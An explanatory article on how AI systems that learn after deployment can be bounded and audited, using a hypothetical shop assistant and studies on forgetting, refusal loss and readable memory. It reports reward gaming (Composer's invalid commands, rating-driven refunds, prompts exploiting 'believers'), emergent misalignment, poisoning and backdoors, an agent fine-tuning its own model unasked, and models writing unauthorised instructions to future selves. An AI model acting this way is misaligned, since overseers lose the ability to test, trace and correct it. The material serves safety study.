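# Designs for bounded and auditable learning by AI systems after deployment

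## What learning after deployment means and what a fixed model guarantees

In artificial intelligence, continual learning is learning that continues after a system's release and has a lasting effect on its behavior. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly do not learn this way. A developer trains a model, stops changing it, tests it and releases it, so people use the same model that the testers examined. A system that keeps learning after release no longer matches the one that was tested. Designs for bounded and auditable learning try to preserve part of that match by restricting what a deployed system can learn and by keeping records that let an outsider check and reverse what it learned.

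### Training, freezing and testing

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another, and the weights determine what the network outputs. They start random, and training adjusts them over very many examples until the outputs become useful. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data, for instance to make it decline dangerous requests. Such training normally happens in large steps before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

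A chatbot can still seem to remember its users while its weights stay fixed, because many products now include a memory store. The system saves notes in files or a database outside the weights. In later sessions, software fetches the relevant notes and adds them to the text that the model receives with the user's question.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, its report is useful because the model it tested is the one that ships. Developers improve their models from user feedback in separate rounds. They collect the feedback, fine-tune a new version, test it and then replace the old one. Nobody outside uses the new version while it trains. Safety work therefore comes after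 all the other training, so no later training can weaken it. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts from the research group Aether, Subramani and Arike call this the last-mover advantage and expect continual learning to remove it.

### Four levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by where a change is stored and how long it lasts. Suppose the model behind a shop's customer-support assistant learned in training that customers may return goods within 30 days, and the shop then extends the period to 60.

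| Level | What carries the change | How long it lasts | The assistant and the new return period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | Nothing | – | Treats each question separately and goes on answering 30 days |
| In-context | The text of the current conversation | Until the session ends | Applies 60 days after a customer pastes in the new policy, then answers 30 to the next customer |
| Storage-based | A memory store | Across sessions | Writes "returns: 60 days" to a file and reads it in later sessions |
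| Parameter-based | The weights | Across sessions | Answers 60 days with no note to read, after training on chats in which staff corrected it |

Their notation puts all four into one expression. After turn $t$ of session $s$, the system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which can include earlier inputs and outputs, memories and the weights. The system draws its answer to an input $x$ from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$, then updates the state from the input, its output and any feedback. For a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every $s$ and $t$, so the distribution depends only on $x$. Two customers who ask the same question in different months may get different wording, because the model picks its words partly at random, but the probability of each answer is the same for both.

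In-context learning changes $z$ during a conversation, after which $z$ returns to its starting state. Because the change doesn't persist, in-context learning is not really continual learning on the definition above, though Pacchiardi and colleagues count it as the lowest level. Testers can produce these changes before release by holding long conversations with the model. The levels at which learning persists are harder to test, because the state a customer meets in month six depends on months of experience that no tester has seen.

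Sources disagree about whether changes to a memory store count as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to weights and treats memory as looking things up. Pacchiardi and colleagues count memory too, which is the better definition for anyone relying on test results. A system with a memory store can change its behavior even when the model's weights are frozen. For example, a stored instruction to give refunds without asking for a receipt changes what the assistant does next week.

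### What is in use in late 2026

Storage-based learning is already common. ChatGPT has had a memory feature since April 2024, and OpenAI describes its current design in terms of hundreds of millions of users and time horizons of several years. That design launched in June 2026 for paying users in the United States, with free users to follow, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026). Anthropic had extended Claude's memory to free users in March, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Businesses can also buy memory for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stored as files that developers can export and edit. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a later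 addition called dreaming, launched as a research preview, which reviews past sessions and rewrites those files, either automatically or after a person has looked at the changes.

Learning by updating a deployed model's weights is still mostly at the research stage. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes deployed language models as largely static and proposes a "sleep" phase for working new knowledge into them. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the weights held before. A model's safety training isn't kept separate from its other abilities, so new training can overwrite it too.

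One substantial exception is Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the team collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions, and deploys the new version if the results are good. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the training also taught Composer to issue invalid tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the team had been discarding examples with such commands and they therefore carried no penalty. The team then counted invalid commands as failures.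 Each version's weights stay fixed while it serves users, so the process is closer to a very fast release schedule than to a model that never stops training.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from September 2026, counts more than 20 startups built around continual learning and describes the same split. Memory and revised instructions are coming into use because they are cheap and a person can inspect and reverse them. Routine weight updates are held back by a lack of trust, and the newsletter guesses that they will first take hold in high-volume work with clear feedback. Composer is a good example of this.

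### How far a system can move from what testers saw

Which part of a system changes does not settle how much it changes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the Aether series, calls updates unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint (the saved version) that went through extensive testing before deployment. Bounded updates keep it within some distance of that checkpoint. In the notation above, with $d$ for some measure of difference in behaviour, bounded learning means that there is a number $B$ such that

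$$d(z_{s,t}, z_{0,0}) \le B \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } t.$$

The formula makes the definition look more precise than it is, because somebody has to choose $d$ and a very large $B$ imposes no practical limit. The post treats bounded and unbounded as ends of a spectrum.

It also separates boundedness from legibility, which is whether people can read what the system learned. Text is usually legible and weight changes usually are not, but learning can have one property without the other. A readable memory that grows without limit could move an assistant far from its tested behaviour, and a weight change that nobody can interpret might be very small. The post describes learning that is both unbounded and unreadable as by far the most dangerous combination. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the public, and might instead keep them in-house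 and sell periodic frozen snapshots. But developers of openly downloadable models may release unbounded learners anyway, and some of the hardest tasks, such as original research, may need them.

### Five assurances

A fixed model gives an outsider five guarantees without anyone having to design for them, and these are the standard for judging every design that lets a system learn.

If $z$ never changes, test results still apply after deployment. Suppose testers find that a model gives a harmful answer to 2 in every 1,000 requests of some kind. Six months later, the underlying rate for the same mix of requests will be the same. The figure may be wrong if the test was poor, and it may not apply if users start asking different things, but it won't become outdated because the model changed. Filters and monitors also depend on the model staying fixed, because developers set them up on the tested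 version. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that once the system has changed, a monitor may flag things the system now handles correctly or miss new kinds of failure. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said more broadly that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that keep learning, Transformer reported.

Learning after deployment is bounded if there is a limit on how much the system can change, and auditable if people can read what it has learned since it was tested. A fixed model meets both conditions trivially, since the limit is zero and there is nothing to read. It still isn't transparent, because nobody can read a base model (the tested model from which later updates start) like a document, but testers have at least probed it.

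People can trace a fixed model's behaviour to its source. When the model does harm, investigators need to examine only the training that produced that version and the input it received, and they can load the same version and try the input again. A name like GPT-4-0613 identifies one specific version. With continual learning, the harm may also come from something the model experienced in deployment, possibly in combination with its original training. The version that did the harm may no longer exist unless someone saved a copy.

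The last assurance is that people can undo changes. A developer who ships a bad version can restore the previous one, and one user's bad conversation leaves no trace in the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's distinction between stores and weights does matter here, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Restoring an entire earlier version avoids that problem but discards everything useful the system has learned since.

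All five assurances depend on the outsider knowing that the model is fixed, but providers say little about how often they update their models. Keeping a model fixed also has drawbacks. A coding model trained in January knows nothing of a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake even after a hundred corrections. These limits create strong pressure to let systems learn, so it matters how much of each assurance a learning system could keep.

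### First proposals

The Oxford Martin piece, written by the AI researcher Fazl Barez, sketches four responses and says that none of them is fully developed:

- Drift bounds: the deployed system must stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers evaluated, and moving too far triggers a new evaluation.
- Update logging: the developer keeps detailed records of what the system learned in deployment.
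- Compartmentalisation: stable parts that carry safety behaviour stay separate from plastic parts that learn.
- Continuous certification: regulators watch the system as it runs instead of approving it once.

Drift bounds limit how much a system can change, and logging makes its changes readable and traceable. Compartmentalisation has to be built into the architecture, since an ordinary network mixes everything in the same weights. Continuous certification is meant to keep test results current, but the piece warns that a system that also learns from its encounters with evaluators may learn to pass evaluations. The list does not include reversal as a separate response. Pacchiardi and colleagues come closer to it with circuit-breakers that pause or roll back learning when a system becomes hard to predict. They pair these with gated adaptation, which stops a system from accumulating experience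 beyond the point where forecasts of its behaviour remain reliable.

### A support assistant with weekly updates

To illustrate the trade-offs with numbers, suppose the shop's assistant learns through one update a week, or 52 a year. Each update is a proposed change to its weights, memory or instructions, built from 50,000 conversations, for a total of 2.6 million conversations a year. All customers share the same version. Let $z_0$ be the version tested before launch and $z_k$ the version after week $k$. The case is hypothetical but plausible. Gradient Flow lists customer-facing work among the clearest early markets because support conversations are repetitive and it is usually clear when a person had to step in.

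Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from continual learning because they lack continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. The assistant's weekly updates differ from such releases because they come from its own conversations, without anyone deciding what the next version should learn.

The update schedule affects how much testing is feasible. Ideally, someone would test a learning system after every step, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider that infeasible where systems adapt often and separately for each user. A shared weekly update produces 52 versions a year, with seven days to test each. Composer's fastest pace, kept up all year, would produce about 1,750 versions.

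Small steps are no protection in themselves. If each update can move the assistant's behaviour by at most $\varepsilon$, and $d$ behaves like an ordinary distance, then all that follows after a year is

$$d(z_{52}, z_0) \le 52\varepsilon.$$

The assistant's total change can come close to $52\varepsilon$ if the weekly updates all shift it in the same direction, for example towards granting refunds because customers who get them stop complaining. This can happen even though each week's change looks small. If the updates shift it in different directions, they will partly cancel and the total will stay well below $52\varepsilon$.

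## Listing the failures that constraints must prevent

Granting refunds too freely is only one way the shop's assistant could go wrong as it learns. Updates can also make it lose old skills, weaken its refusals of dangerous requests, or change its behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover. Customers can push it towards flattery, attackers can tamper with its data to teach it what they want, and another system may change it without anyone's approval. These failures have different causes, and a constraint that prevents one may not prevent another.

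### Forgotten skills and lost refusals

Catastrophic forgetting happens because training adjusts whichever weights reduce errors on the new task, without accounting for the effect on older ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three chat models on four datasets in turn, covering general instructions, school maths problems, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, solved 76.6% of the maths test just after the maths stage, 44.1% after the medical stage and 40.4% after reading comprehension. Its medical score rose from 55.5% to 59.4% during the medical stage, so a team that tested only medical questions would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in maths. The larger Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.1% to 55.3% on maths, then recovered to 64.5% during the reading stage,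 which makes forgetting hard to predict from the list of tasks.

Refusals are more fragile than most skills. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning a chat model on common, harmless datasets weakens its safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, the team's threshold for weakened refusals. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. Its weakened versions complied with 34% to 59% when the team trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of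 an unchanged base model, and with 53% to 84% when the team trained all the weights.

How much training weakened refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with helpful answers, weakened them in all 21 of the adapter runs on the seven main models. Two similar datasets did so in 18 and 15 of 21 runs. Maths problems and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, but maths raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same maths dataset, which had left that model's refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' runs. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by up to 26 points. Approving a type of data once therefore doesn't seem enough to trust it from then on. The shop's assistant would be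 learning from open-ended requests and helpful replies, which look more like Alpaca than like maths problems.

Very little training can make a model unsafe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The assistant's weekly update draws on far more data, 50,000 conversations.

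Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how safety training works. A model learns about harmful subjects in its original training, and safety training then links its internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal. That link depends on relatively few directions in the weights, and fine-tuning makes it easier to disrupt. The team measured how strongly small weight changes affect the model's answers. In one module of the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals after fine-tuning but only about 1.2-fold for science answers.

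Cao and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to tell harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions. At the last position before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusals had weakened. So the models still contain the information that a request is harmful, but it no longer reliably leads to a refusal. The probes can't establish what causes the change. Guo and colleagues went further by copying internal states between the original and fine-tuned models, and identified the final layer as the main place where the model switches from refusing to complying.

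This makes the damage fairly easy to repair once someone notices it. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase could halve the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights.

It is unclear whether screening out the worst examples would prevent harmless training data from making a model less safe. Bach and colleagues ranked harmless examples by gradient, which measures how strongly training on an example changes the weights. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the examples with the largest gradients raised unsafe answers from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on examples near the middle raised them to 5.8%. Guo and colleagues found comparable damage whether they trained on examples from the top of their gradient ranking, the bottom, or a random selection. The two experiments used different data and ranking methods, so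 they don't directly contradict each other. But even in Bach and colleagues' more hopeful result, careful selection more than doubled the original rate of unsafe answers.

Skills and refusals also need separate protection. In Bach and colleagues' four-stage runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities kept the maths score at 70.8% after the medical stage, compared with 55.3% without it. But the penalty barely reduced the average rate of unsafe answers, from 36.7% to 33.5%. A method that confines each new task's weight changes to directions that earlier tasks did not use lowered the unsafe rate to 16.5%, though with wide variation between stages. The model trained with that method finished at 40.4% on maths, far below the 64.5% it reached with no protection.

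### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Besides causing forgetting and lost refusals, training can add behaviour that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked it selected open-ended questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

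The same insecure code had almost no such effect when the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. A common explanation is that training strengthens whatever general tendency would make the examples likely. A malicious character would make an assistant likely to secretly sabotage a user's code, but not to help a teacher. A reviewer who checks only whether the assistant's answers contain bad code would therefore miss the difference between the dangerous dataset and the safe one.

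The side effects can also be merely odd. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began to mention goblins more often after developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. They use the term propensity cross-contamination for cases where changing one tendency accidentally changes an unrelated one. If the shop trained its assistant to be more persuasive about extended warranties, the assistant might also become less honest about delivery dates.

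### Users who reward the wrong thing and users who attack

A system that learns from its users' reactions learns what they approve of, which is not always what is correct. Suppose 1,000 customers a week ask the assistant for refunds they are not entitled to. If 30% would rate a polite refusal positively and 90% would rate a refund positively, refusing them all earns 300 positive ratings and paying them all earns 900. Training on those ratings pushes the assistant towards paying, because the reward doesn't account for the shop's policy. The same kind of training can encourage flattery, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively agreeable. Customer satisfaction tests won't catch the problem, since these behaviours raise satisfaction scores.

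In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately plants data or updates so that the system learns something its operator did not intend. Bach and colleagues note earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety. Ten examples among 50,000 would have much less influence than ten on their own, but an attacker can open many accounts and repeat the attack every week. Attackers can also plant instructions in a memory store or send corrupted updates when many participants train a model together.

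Poisoned data can look harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes one earlier attack that encodes harmful requests and answers so that each example appears innocent, and another that pairs harmless requests with answers that first refuse and then comply. Its own experiments train a model to give harmless answers to harmless requests it initially refused, and test when the model also becomes more willing to answer harmful requests. Every example in such a dataset could pass a check for dangerous content.

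### Changes that nobody approved

The failures described so far all occur through the shop's weekly update, where the shop has a chance to inspect them. But an AI agent with enough access can change a model outside that process.

In September 2026, the security firm Irregular showed how this can happen in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. In the experiment, one openly downloadable model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into a made-up query language and initially got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which changed both the application and future copies of the agent.

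Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. In further experiments, self-modification removed a learned refusal, and a retrained model reproduced sensitive information without access to the original source. The experiment gave the agent unusually broad permissions, but each one is ordinary for a maintenance engineer.

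An unapproved change doesn't require new weights. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a disclosure by OpenAI about models that summarise their work when a long task exceeds the amount of text they can take in at once. During training, some models wrote unauthorised instructions into these summaries, which the next stage of the task inherited. OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its rules) in one training run.

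### Drift and steering call for different defences

Lost skills, weakened refusals and the side effects of narrow training usually come from unplanned drift. Poisoning is deliberate steering by someone who may know the defences. Pacchiardi and colleagues also distinguish drift from steering, and they include the learning system itself among those who might steer. User feedback can cause either, depending on whether customers are just reacting to answers or coordinating their ratings to change the assistant.

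Content filters help mainly against crude attacks. They can remove openly harmful examples but tend to miss harmless ones that weaken safety, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out. Limiting how many conversations each account can contribute makes poisoning harder, but it doesn't stop honest customers' ordinary questions from making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

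Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness, as they can miss harmful behaviour that rarely appears. Suppose an update leaves the assistant complying with 34% of harmful requests, the low end for the weakened Llama models. The chance that it refuses all of 20 randomly chosen harmful requests is $0.66^{20}$, or about 1 in 4,000, so even a small test would almost certainly reveal the problem. But suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a secret phrase. If that phrase occurs in one request in a million, a test with 1,000 ordinary requests has only about a 0.1% chance of including it. Betley and colleagues built a model with a backdoor that gave misaligned answers when a trigger was present and looked normal without it.

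All six failures can make earlier test results out of date, but they differ in which other assurances they break. The table assumes the shop keeps a copy of every version it releases, so it can normally undo a change once it notices the problem.

| Failure | Assurances it breaks | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting | Test results still apply; change is limited | Training on one task lowers scores on others |
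| Loss of refusals | Test results still apply; what was learned can be read; behaviour can be traced | Harmless examples do the damage, so reading them doesn't reveal it and no single example is to blame |
| Emergent misalignment | Test results still apply; change is limited; what was learned can be read | A narrow lesson affects unrelated subjects, and its text does not mention the wider change |
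| Pleasing answers | Test results still apply; change is limited; behaviour can be traced | Thousands of ratings each add a small push in the same direction |
| Poisoning | Test results still apply; what was learned can be read; behaviour can be traced; changes can be undone | Attackers disguise the data and its origin, and a backdoor may go unnoticed until every saved version contains it |
| Unapproved updates | All five | The change bypasses tests, limits and records, and may overwrite the only copy of the earlier version |

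## Keeping what the system learns in memory that people can read

Training can damage refusals and old skills because it changes the weights that carry them. One way to avoid this is to leave the weights unchanged and have the system record what it learns as text. The base model then stays as it was when testers evaluated it, and everything the system has learned since is in files that a person can read.

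### How an agent with fixed weights learns

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to take back a kettle after 45 days. The assistant refuses, and a member of staff overrules it because the shop now accepts returns for 60 days. Learning from this takes four steps:

1. After the conversation, software gives the transcript to a model, often the same one, and asks it to record anything useful for later.
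2. The model writes a short entry, such as "Accept returns within 60 days of delivery", and the software saves it to a file.
3. When another customer asks about a return, the software finds the file and adds its text to the question.
4. The model answers using the text it has just received. Without the file it would go back to answering 30 days.

An entry can be a fact, a rule or a whole procedure, which developers call a skill. The assistant might have a skill for handling damaged parcels, which it opens only when a customer reports damage.

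In the earlier notation, the system after week $k$ is now $z_k = (\theta_0, m_k)$, where $\theta_0$ denotes the tested weights and $m_k$ the memory's contents. All drift comes from $m_k$. Restoring $m_0$ brings back the tested system exactly, and deleting one entry can remove one lesson while keeping the rest. The drift can still be large, since a one-line instruction to grant every refund request could change the assistant's behaviour more than months of retraining.

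### A memory under version control

Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, keeps each agent's memory in what it calls a context repository. This is a folder of text files managed by Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes to their code. According to Letta's *MemFS* documentation, files in a subfolder named "system" go into the model's instructions on every turn. The model sees only the names and descriptions of other files until it needs their contents.

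Every edit to the memory ends in a commit, a saved snapshot with a message about what changed. A diff then compares two snapshots line by line. If the shop's assistant kept its memory this way, one commit might produce this diff:

```
returns.md
- Accept returns within 30 days of delivery.
+ Accept returns within 60 days of delivery.
+ Skip the receipt check if the customer is upset.
```

The minus sign marks a deleted line and the plus signs mark new ones. A manager can see that the assistant learned the new policy correctly but also drew a bad lesson, probably from an angry customer. Reverting the commit would create a new snapshot with the old text, so the history would keep both the mistake and its correction. But reverting would also restore the 30-day rule, because both changes are in the same commit. The manager should instead delete only the last line. A system built for review should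 commit each lesson separately.

This design doesn't require anyone to read the diffs. Letta describes a background process that reviews recent conversations, writes lessons into a separate copy of the memory and merges the copy back automatically. Another process reorganises a cluttered memory into 15 to 25 files. This can affect almost every line, so a reviewer could easily miss one altered rule among hundreds of moved ones. Git also detects conflicts only where edits overlap in the text. If one file gives customers 30 days and another gives them 60, Git will merge both without a warning.

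### Deploying only text that has passed tests

*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes how BMO Financial Group maintains an agent that audits the income documents, tax forms and financial statements in mortgage applications. The agent uses more than 100 skills, which a model originally wrote from 78 policy documents, and each skill links to the policy clause it came from. Under ESCROW, a model may propose revisions to the skills, but only a tested version can replace the current one.

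A round of maintenance starts by turning human reviewers' corrections into test cases with known answers. Several copies of a model each study a different batch of failures and suggest edits. The software discards edits that too few copies agree on, and a model rewrites the affected skills. The agent then works through the test cases using the new version. That version is rejected if its pass rate in any category of case is more than 5% below the rate at the start of the round, even if its overall pass rate has risen. In one experiment, this rule rejected four of nine new versions, all four of which had looked like improvements on overall accuracy and cost. The lessons kept for payslips included a branch that separates salaried from hourly workers and a rule against deriving totals.

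On 210 cases set aside for testing, the agent passed 80.0% with ESCROW's skills, 71.0% with those from an earlier automatic method called AutoSkill, and 60.0% with skills that the bank's experts had edited by hand. A case counted as passed if at least one of three attempts was right, which is a lenient standard for an auditor. ESCROW also came first when the agent had only one attempt at each case.

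Shu and colleagues also tested whether repeated rewriting erodes earlier lessons by replaying four successive 15-day periods of real feedback, each with 210 cases. ESCROW normally keeps the cases it has solved in a "regression pool" and retests a sample of them in later rounds. The pass rate on past cases stayed near 84% with the pool but fell from 85.7% to 70% without it. The agent handled each round's new cases about equally well either way. An agent can therefore forget even when its weights don't change, because a rewritten skill can drop a detail that an earlier case depended on. On unseen cases, the pool's advantage was only about 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

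ESCROW produces a diff for every revision, and a compliance officer can review it. The loop can also redeploy skills automatically, so the bank still has to decide whether to require a person's approval.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to the shop's assistant. Its support agent carries no hidden memory between sessions. Longer-lived knowledge must enter through versioned artifacts, such as a prompt (the standing instructions to the model) or a dated snapshot of the help articles. About once a week, software combines and mutates the best existing prompts and scores the results on evaluation data. A prompt that breaks a business rule scores zero however well it does otherwise, which would stop the shop's system from raising its ratings by abandoning its refund policy. The selected prompt then goes through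 regression checks and a staged release, and the system can return to the previous version if live checks fail.

In a two-week trial on randomly assigned users, the share of product and technical questions resolved without a human agent rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. For cancellations, it rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. On a separate set of 356 decisions, the accuracy of routing people to the right human team rose from 38.2% to 68.8%. The older system used for comparison had a handwritten prompt and a fixed search process. LinkedIn changed both at once, so these gains can't be credited to learned text alone. The trial was also too short to show whether a year of weekly changes would cause drift.

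### Learning instructions instead of weights

LinkedIn's weekly search is an example of prompt optimisation, in which a program improves a model's instructions by trial and error and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) asked what happens when the reward is flawed, as customer ratings would be for the shop. They used the method introduced in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026). One model attempts a batch of tasks under the current instructions. A second, stronger model reads the attempts and their scores and proposes new instructions. If the new instructions score better on the same batch, GEPA adds them to a pool of candidates for further changes. At the end, it picks the candidate with the best average score on separate tasks.

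In one of the three test settings, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The reward favoured agreeing with users whose history showed blind trust in AI and giving sensible answers to sceptical users. When training on this reward changed the model's weights, the model rarely mentioned in its written reasoning why it treated the two groups differently. GEPA instead wrote the strategy into the model's instructions. Biddulph's *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) reproduces a prompt that sorts people into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer" and tells the model to validate the believer's suspicions. If the shop's AI system learned from ratings this way, a manager might find a sentence in its instructions about giving angry customers refunds, whereas retraining would have left only many small changes to weights.

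Biddulph and Carroll then had a model delete the passages about exploiting the reward. Exploitation fell, and performance by the intended standard rose. This was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers told the model which exploit to remove. Most of the optimisation runs also included open requests for exploits. In rare cases, exploitation partly persisted because leftover phrases indirectly encouraged it.

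In two of the three settings, no prompt fully matched the performance of training the weights, although that training needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts at the tasks. The researchers chose exploits simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning. For more complicated exploits, they expect reading the prompt to be about as informative as reading the model's reasoning, but not necessarily more so.

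### Can text carry everything a system needs to learn?

The Aether researchers want safety researchers to push the field towards storing memories as text rather than in weights. Their ideal is close to today's coding agents, which write memories in ordinary language through visible commands and let people edit them freely. They also think text could remain the standard if it is adopted early, because developers who have built tools around readable memories and rely on them to find bugs would switch only if a weight-based method were considerably better. They don't expect text to be used for everything, because some lessons will be more efficient to store in weights.

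Letta, which has a commercial interest in the question, adds that text can be moved to a new model when the old one is retired, but that anything learned in the old model's weights is lost.

Safety researchers are far from agreeing on this. Aether surveyed a small group and published answers from nine respondents. They were generally sceptical that researchers can favour safer designs without speeding up AI progress more than safety, though they saw an earlier set of proposals than the one published. One doubted that a few researchers could change which approach wins. Another warned that agents might hide signals to each other in ordinary sentences, or write so much that human review becomes nearly impossible. Five of the seven who gave a forecast put the chance of widespread continual learners within three years below 50%. Aether calls the survey low-effort, and with so few respondents,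 the objections are more informative than the counts.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) that open-ended learning requires changes to the weights. His examples of real learning are a game-playing program that starts from nothing and becomes an expert, and a person who spends 20 years in a new career. In both cases, he says, later learning builds on earlier learning, and no set of notes given to a 15-year-old could replace those 20 years.

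To illustrate the point, Byrnes imagines a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read as it works. He predicts that it could not solve hard new problems in the subject. The model produces each word by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and he thinks a chain of unfamiliar concepts like this needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows. The model can write notes to itself between words, but Byrnes thinks the notes, like the textbooks, are just text that it must interpret from scratch each time with the same unchanged weights.

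A commenter on the post replied that writing does get around the limit on consecutive steps. A model could work out one concept, write an explanation suited to itself, and start from it when working out the next. Training could make it better at writing such explanations. The commenter also doubted that most useful work, including AI research, needs learning as deep as inventing linear algebra. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it, so the dispute rests on arguments about how models work.

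The dispute hardly matters for the shop, because a 60-day return period, a new courier and a faulty batch of kettles all involve concepts the base model already has, and one sentence is enough to explain each. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* argues that memory and context can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Byrnes's argument is stronger for a system meant to do original science for years without a new base model.

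### How much memory systems gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured what current systems actually learn from experience. They built six sequences of related tasks, including sales forecasting, poker and questions about an unfamiliar database that changes its structure halfway through. Each system ran with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every task. With $\bar r$ for the average score and $r_{\max}$ for the best possible one,

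$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{experience}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 available points, or 25%. This measure separates learning from ability, because a strong model that learns nothing gets zero on it.

| How the system keeps its experience | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
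| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history in the model's context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| A notepad that the model rewrites | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant | – | 20.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | – | 8.6% |

Keeping the full history, the simplest method, gave the highest gain of any system tested. Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, within wide margins of error, but had a lower overall score. ACE cost $62.80 a run, compared with $18.40 for the full history. Asawa and colleagues found that memory systems stored false generalisations and outdated beliefs, and that agents often persisted in early mistakes after feedback showed they were wrong.

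The shop can't use the winning method because its 50,000 weekly conversations, at 500 tokens each, would come to 25 million tokens, 25 times what fits in a million-token context. It has to select and summarise, and the notepads lost information at that step. The models in the table date from February and March 2026 and have stronger successors, so the exact gains are probably out of date. The benchmark left out systems that update their weights and used sequences of only tens of tasks, so its results can't settle whether Byrnes is right.

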